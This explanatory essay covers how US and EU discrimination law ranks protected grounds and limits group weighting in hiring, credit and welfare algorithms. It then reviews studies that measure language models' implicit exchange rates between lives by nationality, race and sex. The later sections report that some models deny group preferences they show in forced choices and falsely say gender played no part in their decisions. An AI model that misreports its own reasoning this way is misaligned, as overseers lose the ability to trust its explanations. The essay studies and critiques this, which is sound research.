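Indian law requires officials to give some named groups priority. Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union mostly ranks protected attributes, which lawyers call grounds, rather than groups. Race usually has stronger protection than age, but Black and white people have the same formal protection against racial discrimination. People who design fairness frameworks for the US or EU have to work with the ranking of grounds that legislators and judges have made, and have little freedom to add a ranking of groups.

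### Three levels of scrutiny

When an American public body treats people differently, the Constitution requires a reason, and how good the reason must be depends on the attribute.

| Attribute | Level of scrutiny | What the public body must show |
|---|---|---|
| Race, national origin | Strict | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose |
| Sex | Intermediate | The rule is substantially related to an important purpose |
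| Age, disability | Rational basis | The rule is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose |

The US Supreme Court gave age the lowest level of scrutiny in 1976, when it upheld a Massachusetts rule that retired state police officers at 50. The judges thought that older people had not suffered the same history of deliberate mistreatment as racial minorities, and that most people can expect to grow old. In 1985 they put intellectual disability at the same level, partly because it can affect what a person is able to do. A rule can still fail at this level. In the same case, the court ruled against a Texas city that had required a special permit for a home for people with intellectual disabilities, because the requirement rested on prejudice.

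Strict scrutiny applies to any classification by race, so a rule that favours Black people faces the same test as one that harms them. In a 1995 dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out the odd result that a government can compensate women for past discrimination more easily than it can compensate Black people, although the constitutional guarantee of equal protection was mainly meant for freed slaves. Compensating older or disabled people is easier still. Utah's antibody score gave points for race, sex and age, and the points for race were the hardest to defend in court.

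The federal government now defends strict limits on racial preferences, whichever group they favor. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that racial preferences may only remedy specific, identified, unlawful discrimination and must have an end date. A welfare office that had itself unlawfully targeted group A might meet the first condition, but one that pointed to discrimination in society at large would not. A weight that lasts until the groups have equal chances would fail the second.

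The opinion also objects that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" are arbitrary and too broad. Utah's single non-white category supports this objection, because it combined groups at very different risk. But "women" and "people over 65" are broad categories too, so breadth alone doesn't explain why race should face the strictest test.

The Constitution doesn't bind private employers, but federal statutes do. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability in one direction only. The age statute protects workers aged 40 and over, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that it lets an employer favour an older worker over a younger one. The disability statute gives no claim to someone who alleges worse treatment for *not* having a disability. Federal law thus leaves employers the most room to give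 extra weight to a named group on age and disability, the two grounds with the weakest constitutional protection, though some states also protect younger workers.

### Different cut-offs for a job test

In the 1980s the federal employment service ranked jobseekers on an aptitude test by comparing each person only with others in the same group (Black, Hispanic or all other applicants). If 60 correct answers beat 80% of one group and 50% of another, the service would report that result to employers as a score of 80 for someone in the first group and 50 for someone in the second.

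Congress ended this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The list omits age and disability, so this provision would not stop an employer from lowering the cut-off for applicants over 50 or for disabled applicants. Disability law can even require an employer to change how it tests a particular person.

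The ban has no stated exception for a test that underestimates one group. Courts have found some flexibility for physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court accepted that the FBI could in principle require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female ones, if the two numbers reflected the same level of fitness. It is much less clear that a court would accept the same reasoning for a model that scores CVs. It is also unsettled whether every such model counts as an "employment-related test".

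The ban prevents American employers from explicitly setting different cut-offs for men and women on a hiring test, the method that did best in Lipton and colleagues' experiments. An employer that uses sex only to train the model might still face a claim, because that too alters results on the basis of sex.

The ban doesn't cover lenders or welfare offices, which have their own rules. American credit law forbids lenders from treating applicants differently by race or sex, but its regulations let a scoring system favour applicants aged 62 or over. So the lender in the earlier example could not openly set a separate cut-off by race, but could set a lower one for the elderly.

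### The same burden of proof for majorities

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth-corrections agency. It passed her over for a promotion in favour of a lesbian woman, then demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. The federal appeals court for her region ruled against her because she couldn't show "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. The court required this of claimants from a majority group.

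In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that courts can't require more of a claimant for belonging to a majority group, because Title VII protects each individual. The Court did not decide whether the agency had discriminated against Ames.

The old requirement weighted evidence. It might have been defensible as a statement about probabilities, if employers discriminate against majorities less often, but it made one person's claim harder to prove because of what other employers do. For designers, this means an applicant who loses a place because a system gives extra weight to a named group can sue on the same terms as anyone else.

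*Ames* concerned disparate treatment, or treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes this but argues that the same reasoning covers disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. Several legal scholars had maintained that white men can't bring disparate-impact claims, and in 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights agreed. On their reading, disparate-impact law protects historically disadvantaged groups, while on the office's it protects any group that a practice disadvantages.

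### The retreat from disparate impact

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, which excluded far more Black than white workers, and neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A claim has three steps:

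1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

Under disparate-impact doctrine, an employer can't offset a discriminatory test by promoting more members of the group it disadvantaged. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates for promotion to welfare supervisor passed a written exam, against 80% of white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white ones, and argued that this result made up for the exam. The Supreme Court disagreed, because promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those the exam had wrongly excluded.

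In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 went further, concluding that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. In the office's view, a disparity matters only as evidence of probable intent. A practice need only be rational or helpful to pass the second step, and aptitude tests and background checks get the benefit of the doubt.

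The third step would become harder too. Suppose a hiring model is 82% accurate and selects Black applicants at 60% of the white rate, while an alternative is 81% accurate and selects them at 85% of the white rate. On the office's reading, the employer could keep the first model because the alternative is slightly less effective, or even because the alternative's effectiveness is open to reasonable debate.

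The weak point of this reading is *Griggs*, where Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office replies that the risk of hidden intent was serious, since the company had kept its jobs segregated and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true, but the Supreme Court wrote that good intent did not save the company. A group of former EEOC leaders also objects that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The former leaders call disparate impact one of the few legal checks on untested hiring software. The office's best support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a similar rule in voting law to cases with a strong inference of intent. The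 Court could do the same to Title VII.

Agencies have acted without waiting for the court. The Justice Department dropped its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These rules mattered because, since 2001, individuals have been unable to sue recipients of federal money over unintentional racial effects, which left enforcement to the agencies.

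The EEOC voted on 29 June 2026 to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, according to CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel staff. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's guidelines on selection tests, which contain the four-fifths rule, had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review describes a plan for final action in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not stop other agencies from using the guidelines.

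Title VII is still in force. Husch Blackwell stresses that the opinion doesn't bind federal courts and that employees and states can still sue. Under two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, employers can still take some voluntary affirmative action to correct imbalances in traditionally segregated jobs, if the plan is temporary and doesn't unnecessarily harm others.

### New York City's audits and Colorado's exception

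State and local laws matter more when federal agencies withdraw. New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. Before using one to screen candidates, an employer must have an independent auditor check it and must publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor counts two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the summary gives each category's impact ratio:

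impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss a disparity in who is selected. Suppose two groups are the same size and half of each scores above the median, but 8% of one and 2% of the other score in the top 5%. The published ratio is 1, but if the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.25.

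By including the 14 combinations, the city avoids the mistake of the court that would not let Black women combine claims of race and sex discrimination. But the required calculations leave out age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The audit therefore gives disparities on those four grounds a weight of zero, though other laws still forbid discrimination on all of them. Within race and sex, the rule treats every group the same way.

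An auditor may omit the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the people in the data, but must then publish the category's size and selection rate. Suppose 30 of 2,000 applicants are Pacific Islander women, and the tool selects three of them. The summary might omit their ratio, but a reader could still compare their 10% selection rate with the others. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because if a category had two members and the tool selected both, its 100% rate would become the standard for every other category. But the threshold is a share of the data, as in subgroup fairness, so among 100,000 applicants the auditor could omit the ratio for a category of 1,999 people.

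The audit law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.2 has met its duty under that law, and an applicant who objects has to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, was broader. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" on grounds that included age, disability and limited English as well as race and sex. It exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Statutes rarely let an algorithm favour named groups in this way, though the exception could not override Title VII's ban on separate cut-offs. In August 2025, lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes, so designers would need to check the current text before relying on the exception.

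### Two European directives

The EU ranks grounds more openly, through the scope of its legislation. In 2000 it adopted two directives, which member states had to turn into national law. Howard's *EU Anti-discrimination Law* sets out how the directives differ.

| | Race directive | Employment directive |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Racial or ethnic origin | Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
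| Areas covered | Work, social security, healthcare, education, goods and services, housing | Work only |
| Public body to promote equality | Required | Not required |
| When direct discrimination is allowed | Genuine job requirements, positive action | The same, plus exceptions for religious employers, for age, and for public security, health and the rights of others |

Sex comes between the two. Other directives cover sex discrimination at work and in goods and services, but not in education.

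The race directive applies if a European welfare office's model wrongly flags an ethnic minority more often than other applicants. Neither directive covers the same disparity for disabled applicants, though national law may. The race directive doesn't cover nationality as such, so it would cover the disparity that Amsterdam chose to repair only if that disparity indicated discrimination by ethnic origin.

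Both directives protect people against discrimination on specified grounds, whether or not they belong to a particular group. In *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian electricity company had put meters six or seven metres up in mainly Roma districts but 1.7 metres up elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice allowed a non-Roma shopkeeper in one of these districts to complain of ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. A fairness audit that sorts people only by their own ethnicity would classify her as unaffected.

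### Should the grounds be equal?

Timing explains much of the European ranking. In February 2000 the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government, and the other member states wanted to show that they opposed racism. They adopted the race directive within seven months of the proposal. In *The Case for a Considered Hierarchy of Discrimination Grounds in EU Law*, Howard calls the result political pragmatism, but adds that Europe might otherwise never have got such broad protection against racial discrimination.

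Her earlier article, from 2006, defends a different hierarchy. She would give the strongest protection to "suspect" grounds, a concept she takes from the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces a separate human-rights treaty. A ground is suspect if discrimination on it affects rights closely linked to human dignity or the political process. She would make such discrimination illegal in many areas of life, with few and precise exceptions. Race, sex, religion and sexual orientation would qualify as suspect, but disability and age would not, because they can affect whether someone is able or available to do a job.

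Howard's reason for treating disability differently supports making exceptions better than it supports ranking disability lower. A fire service may need to reject someone who uses a wheelchair, but that has no bearing on whether a welfare model should flag disabled people's medical expenses. Religion can also make someone unavailable for work at certain times, and Howard says employers should accommodate it. Employers already have to accommodate disability, though accommodation can't make every job possible.

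Later case law also weakens her ranking. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), a man with a psychiatric condition had lost his right to vote because he was under partial guardianship. The European Court of Human Rights held that restricting the rights of a group that had suffered so much discrimination required "very weighty reasons", the same phrase it uses for suspect grounds. The case concerned voting, the right most closely tied to the political process.

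The case for equal protection is strongest for people who belong to more than one group. A shop that turns away a Muslim woman of Turkish origin breaks the race directive if it objected to her ethnicity, but breaks neither 2000 directive if it objected to her religion. She may be unable to prove which it was. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in the case of David Parris, an Irish lecturer. His pension scheme would provide for a surviving partner only if the couple had married or registered a partnership before he turned 60, which Irish law had made impossible for him and his male partner. The court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, and held that combining the two grounds could not create any.

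Xenidis (2017), in *Shaking the normative foundations of EU equality law*, argues that such hierarchies undermine the uniform principle of equality that the EU proclaims, but doesn't want identical rules for grounds as different as age and race. This position is closer to Howard's than it first appears, since both would extend protection against disability and age discrimination beyond work. There seems to be a strong case for covering the same areas of life on every ground, but only a weak one for identical exceptions, because a minimum age for driving is reasonable and a racial test is not.

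In 2008 the European Commission proposed extending protection on the employment directive's grounds to most of the areas the race directive covers, declaring that "there can be no hierarchy" in protection from discrimination. Every member state had to agree, and they never did. The proposal formally remained under negotiation for many years, although Xenidis describes it as rejected. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it because it saw little prospect of agreement.

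### Which devices are lawful

EU law allows positive action to make up for disadvantages linked to a protected ground, such as sex. The limits come mostly from cases about women's employment. An employer may prefer a woman over an equally qualified man if it considers his individual circumstances. In *Badeck* (2000), the Court of Justice accepted rules that reserved training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women. Later that year, in *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a less qualified woman. So a separate cut-off for a disadvantaged group is legally safer when it decides who gets an interview than when it decides who gets the job.

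| | Aggregate disparity budget | Per-group limit | Group-specific cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hiring | Usable for monitoring, but no defence if one step excludes a group without good reason | A minimum accuracy for every group is probably lawful; fixed racial shares of jobs are not | Banned on tests by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin; federal law leaves room to favour older or disabled applicants |
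| American public programmes | Usable for monitoring | The same minimum for everyone is probably lawful | By race, almost never lawful; by sex, sometimes; by age or disability, usually |
| EU | Usable for monitoring, but doesn't excuse an unjustified disadvantage to one group | Probably lawful, and may help to prevent indirect discrimination | Lawful only as limited positive action, with more room for age and disability |

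The largest gap in American law concerns an operator who applies one cut-off to everyone but chooses between models by comparing their results by race. Suppose the welfare office adopts system 2 because system 1 fails group Z. The office has chosen a system for its effect on a group, without using anyone's group to decide a case.

Both sides can cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case if it had used the results. But the court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Comparing models before anyone applies looks like this kind of design, so it seems easier to defend than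 changing models after seeing who would lose a job, which resembles what New Haven did.

The Office of Legal Counsel takes a harder line, arguing that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An appeals court had rejected a claim of that kind in 2023 and upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A designer can lower the risk by fixing the limits before testing any model, applying the same limit to every group, and recording how well each model performs its task. Choosing a model because it reads disabled migrants' papers correctly is easier to defend than choosing it because it flags the right number of them.

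## Where the weights come from: public opinion, affected people and language models

The law forbids some weights and permits others, but it almost never specifies a number. If the welfare office may count a pointless check on an older applicant more heavily than one on a younger applicant, someone still has to decide how much more. The board could decide alone, or ask the public or the people the system affects. If it gives part of the work to a language model that tends to favour some groups, it may also end up with weights it did not choose.

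### What the public thinks

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 US residents online for *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asking 598 about hiring and 595 about bail. All participants read about an algorithm, trained on past human decisions, that recommends whom to interview or release. Some read nothing more. Others also read that, among people with similar records, the algorithm favoured historically marginalised groups (the "affirmative" version), favoured historically privileged groups, or treated everyone alike. The descriptions did not name any specific group.

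In the hiring study, people rated the equal-treatment algorithm fairest. On a scale from 0 to 6, its average rating was 0.67 points above that of the algorithm with no further description. The affirmative algorithm scored 0.55 points below that baseline, and the one favouring privileged groups scored 1.44 below. For bail, people rated the affirmative algorithm and the one favouring privileged groups about equally badly.

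In hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm. Liberals rated it about as highly as the algorithm that treated groups equally, while conservatives rated it about as poorly as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, the clear division was by race, with non-white participants more favourable to the affirmative algorithm than white participants. These divisions were modest. The interaction between outlook or race and the type of algorithm explained 2–3% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, compared with 14–24% for the type of algorithm itself.

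Lima and colleagues also asked participants which groups had been marginalised. Racial minorities came up in 81.6% of answers, women or men in 23.1%, people on low incomes in 15.6% and LGBTQ+ people in 12.8%. No other group, including disabled people, reached 10%. Liberals named most of these groups more often, and in the bail study white participants named racial minorities less often. They conclude that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalised. That is plausible, but the main analysis relates politics and race separately to support for these algorithms and to views on who is marginalised, and doesn't test whether people who name more groups are also more supportive.

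A third of the design tested whether a reminder of injustice would change participants' ratings. Some participants first read two paragraphs about discrimination in hiring or bail, which made no detectable difference. The paragraphs contained no figures and named no groups, so they gave a sceptic little reason to reconsider. Evidence that this office had checked group A twice as often as everyone else might be more persuasive, but nobody tested that.

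An office that took its weights from such a survey would give race far more weight than disability, mostly because people in the United States think of race first. Asking about concrete cases, as Facebook did when it had users rate hateful posts, partly avoids this problem.

### Why a majority can't settle a minority's claim

Suppose the welfare office lets its applicants vote on the two systems compared earlier. System 1 is somewhat better for groups W, X and Y and much worse for Z, so it wins by 95% to 5% if everyone votes for the system that serves them better. A vote doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses, so it protects Z even less than the population-weighted mean does.

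Voters may be more generous than that, but a claim to repair also depends on facts that a vote can't change. The people whom officials left alone had the least reason to notice that group A was being targeted, so 60% of residents may not believe it happened even if the office's archives show that it did.

A minority can't be the only judge of its own claim either. Members of group A know better than anyone how a pointless check harms them, but they also benefit from a high weight, which would disadvantage group B. It seems sensible to consult group A about the harm and rely on records for the history. An accountable body can then choose the weight, within limits that stop a large group from voting away a small group's protection.

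### Turning answers into numbers

People can judge concrete choices, though few could say offhand whether group A's weight should be 1.2 or 2. A resident who supports the repair from the first section in effect gives group A a weight of at least 1.17, the break-even figure. If she would reject a repair that spares 30 applicants in group A and burdens 60 in group B, her weight for A is at most 2. A few more questions would narrow the range. To find a per-group limit, an interviewer could describe higher and higher error rates for one group until she calls the system unacceptable whatever its other benefits.

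A respondent's answers may apply only to the subject she was asked about. Lima and colleagues cite one study in which laypeople preferred equal true and false positive rates for predicting child maltreatment, and another in which laypeople preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions.

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, ask people to weight definitions of fairness instead of groups. Three either-or choices produce eight measures:

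- Compare matched individuals, or compare group averages.
- Accept differences that reflect estimated merit, or treat them as signs of systemic disadvantage.
- Count predictions for everyone, or only for people who truly qualify.

Each measure is the ratio of the unprivileged group's result to the privileged group's, and 1 means parity. Stakeholders weight the measures and negotiate a compromise, which then guides the model's training.

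This lets a conservative and a progressive each see their own view represented in the formula. But someone has to name the privileged group before the negotiation starts. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a new model raises one ratio from 0.60 to 0.90 and lowers another from 0.97 to 0.92. In a sum with equal weights, the first change counts six times as much as the second because it is larger.

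*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing people the available trade-offs before they choose. Its framework has a decision-maker, such as a lender, and decision subjects, who gain or lose from those decisions. A social planner scores how the gains and losses fall across groups. The method finds the Pareto front, the set of policies for which neither the decision-maker's result nor the planner's score can improve without making the other worse.

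In an example using German credit data, a lender with separate rules for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum return if fairness meant improving outcomes for the worst-off group, but less than 75% if it meant removing the gap between groups entirely. These trade-offs depend on earlier choices, including how much harm to attribute to a refused loan and which theory of justice the planner follows.

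Neither framework specifies who counts as a stakeholder or what to do when stakeholders can't agree. Suppose three representatives, only the third of whom represents group A, propose weights of 1, 1 and 4 for that group. The office should make the repair if it uses the mean, which is 2, but not if it uses the median, which is 1. Using the mean rewards exaggeration, since the third representative could ask for 40. The median removes most of the incentive to exaggerate, but group A's representative can then never change the result.

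Allocating the seats requires the same choice as before, between equal weight for each group and equal weight for each person. Some of the people with the most at stake, such as undocumented migrants, may also not want to attend a meeting at a government office.

### How to derive an exchange rate between lives

A language model can contain weights that nobody proposed. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of text and then adjusts its answers, without anyone writing down how much a life in each country should count. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such weights in five steps:

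1. They write outcomes in which some number of people from a given country are saved from a terminal illness, varying the number and the country.
2. They show the model two outcomes and ask which state of the world it would prefer. It may answer only "A" or "B".
3. They repeat each question and swap the order of the options. Some models nearly always pick "A" when they have no clear preference, and averaging over both orders turns this into a tie.
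4. They give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as closely as possible.
5. For each country, they fit a curve that relates utility to the number of people saved, and find the numbers at which two countries' utilities are equal.

The fourth step uses a Thurstonian model, which treats each utility as a bell curve. The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

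P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. The curve in the fifth step is

U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Here *b* is the utility of saving one person, and *a* is how strongly the answers respond to the number of people.

Suppose saving one Japanese person has a utility of 0.60 and saving one American has a utility of −0.55, each with a variance of 0.5, and *a* is 0.5 for both countries. The model would choose the Japanese person about 87% of the time. Saving *N* Americans would have the same utility as saving that one person when ln(*N*) = 1.15/0.5, so *N* is about ten.

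Small changes in the answers can alter this rate greatly. If the gap in utility were half as large, the model would choose the Japanese person 72% of the time, and the rate would fall from ten to about three. If the gap stayed the same but *a* fell to 0.25, the rate would rise to about 100. So a very high exchange rate may mean only that the model's answers hardly depend on how many people are saved.

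### What the first tests found

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. They note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

Weighting lives unequally isn't always a mistake. A prioritarian might give extra weight to saving people in poor countries because they are worse off. That reasoning can't justify favouring Japanese people over Americans by ten to one, however. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen that figure.

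Mazeika and colleagues suggest replacing a model's weights with those of a citizen assembly, a randomly selected panel of ordinary people. In their experiment, another language model played the citizens, using profiles drawn from US census data. Training a small model on the panels' votes raised its agreement with their majority verdicts from 73.2% to 90.6%, which shows that developers can change the weights. But no actual citizen took part, and each question went to only six simulated citizens, so a group making up 10% of the population would be missing from about half the panels.

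### Race, sex and immigration status

In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium ran the published code on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status (*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, 2025). The table shows some of the rates, mostly for saving people from terminal illness.

| Exchange rate | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White lives per Black life | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 |
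| White lives per South Asian life | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 |
| White lives per non-white life | GPT-5 | About 20 |
| White lives per South Asian life | Kimi K2 | 799 |
| Men's lives per woman's life | Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 1.5 |
| Men's lives per woman's life | GPT-5 Mini | 4.35 |
| Immigration agents' lives per undocumented immigrant's life | Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 7,000 |

Nearly every model ranked white people and men lowest. The exception was Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's xAI, which weighted races and sexes almost equally. arctotherium thinks xAI did this deliberately, but gives no direct evidence. Nationality showed no consistent pattern across models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most valued nationality was valued only 33% more than the least valued.

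The results also depended on what the question measured. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a year of healthy life for a white person about half the weight of a year for anyone else, a much smaller difference than when it compared people saved from illness. When it compared deaths, Middle Eastern people ranked below white people, though many of the answers were unusable.

The immigration results suggest that some rates reflect the wording more than the people. GPT-5's figures imply that an "undocumented immigrant" counted roughly 11 times as much as an "illegal alien", although the two labels often describe the same person. A commenter on *Frontier LLM Race Sex Exchange Rates* guessed that models respond to how favourable a group's label sounds in their training data. If so, the weights for "mother" and "father" should be closer than those for "women" and "men". Even a preference between words could do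 harm in a welfare office if one caseworker writes "undocumented" in a file and another writes "illegal".

### The 2026 dashboard

The *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It was made by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that employs several of the people who wrote *Utility Engineering*. The dashboard ranks prominent people, companies and countries, but doesn't compare the value of lives. For countries, the Center asks each model which country's growing influence it would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. Someone can welcome Norway's influence more than Russia's and still value Norwegian and Russian lives equally.

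The scores use the Elo scale from chess. A lead of 400 points means a model would choose the higher-ranked country about ten times for each time it chose the other. This ratio measures how consistently the model chooses, so it doesn't show that the model would trade ten lives in the lower-ranked country for one in the higher-ranked country.

The dashboard also leaves out refusals. If a model usually declined to compare two countries but chose the same one whenever it answered, its ranking would look decisive. Readers can look for such cases in the outcomes the Center for AI Safety publishes for each pair. The Center asked each question once in each order, with the models' extended reasoning turned off, but requested a brief reason before each choice.

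### Rewording the question

The wording in *Utility Engineering* omits what happens to the people in the option the model rejects, so a model might treat the question as a choice between two pieces of good news, without assuming that anyone dies as a result. One reader reran the published code on GPT-4o after rewording each option to state who would be saved and who would die.

| GPT-4o exchange rate | Original wording | Cost made explicit |
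|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | About 12 | About 2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the differences between them shrank sharply. Even with the original wording, the rerun produced a rate of 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, compared with about ten in the paper.

Mazeika replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities needn't match, and that letting a model reason first brings the rates much closer to one-to-one. The reply is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the headline claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life. A single rate can't describe the model if the rate changes with details that most readers would think irrelevant.

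Mazeika and colleagues had tested other changes, including seven languages, typing errors and different labels for the options, and found that utilities stayed highly correlated. But the correlation across many different outcomes can stay high even when the small gaps between nationalities change, and the exchange rate magnifies those gaps.

### Allowing a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the nationality result disappeared when GPT-4o could express indifference. It rated lives from every country equally on a scale with a neutral midpoint, but a hierarchy returned on a four-point scale without one. In a separate test on opinion surveys, reversing the order of the answer options or changing their format often shifted models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

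Other models also often choose neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 of them and found that they chose "equal preference" or "depends" for 48.2% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences when those options were available.

But a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), adding a "skip" option rarely changed measured preferences by more than five percentage points, and when models did answer, they favoured much the same groups as before. A model could skip 90% of the questions and still choose the same group in all the rest.

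A forced-choice test is more informative when an employer has one interview slot, because the system will have to choose someone. A welfare office can check both applicants or neither, so a test without a neutral answer would exaggerate the problem there.

### Are there stable weights to find?

If a model's answers come from stable weights, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, each better than the last, and comparing every version with 30 fixed alternatives. GPT-5.4 passed the test in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54.1% without reasoning and 74.3% with it.

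The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, its results cast doubt on the claim in *Utility Engineering* that preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. That paper mainly checked whether a model's choices among a fixed set of outcomes were consistent with each other. A model can pass such a check without responding sensibly when an outcome changes.

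A sentence of context can also shift the results. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked five families of models which of two groups to save from death, and added short cues, such as a user's preference for one group. On average, a cue changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points. In an extreme case from a test of stereotypes, DeepSeek chose one group 47% of the time without a cue, but 2% or 95% of the time after a one-sentence cue, depending on which group the cue favoured.

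In 44% of the life-saving tests where the model treated both groups equally without a cue, it was easier to push towards one group than the other. Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect.

### From test answers to real decisions

Forced-choice tests can find patterns that a direct question would miss, because a model may favour some people over thousands of comparisons even if it answers that it favours no one. But they are poor evidence of how many lives a model would trade in practice, because a hospital's request would include medical records and instructions, and the studies above show that much smaller changes in context can alter the answer.

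Tests closer to ordinary decisions can find a consistent bias with a small overall effect. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) gave seven models disputes from workplaces, families, schools and public life, in which two people proposed different decisions. They varied only the two people's genders. When a man and a woman swapped roles, the models changed their decision in 8.1% of cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 99% of those changes followed the woman's proposal. Across all the mixed-gender disputes, though, the models supported the woman's proposal only 52% to 55% of the time. The models often reported that gender played no part even when swapping it changed their decision, so their explanations aren't a reliable check for bias.

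The welfare office could run the same kind of test on its own work. Suppose it takes 1,000 past applications, changes only the stated nationality, and has the model assess both versions. If 35 applicants are flagged only when labelled migrants and five only when labelled citizens, the migrant label adds a net 30 flags per 1,000 applications. Unlike an exchange rate between lives, that figure describes a decision the office makes. The office should keep the usual notes and instructions in each file, since these can affect the result, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model. It would also need to compare error rates between real groups, because the test leaves each applicant's address, language and work history unchanged.
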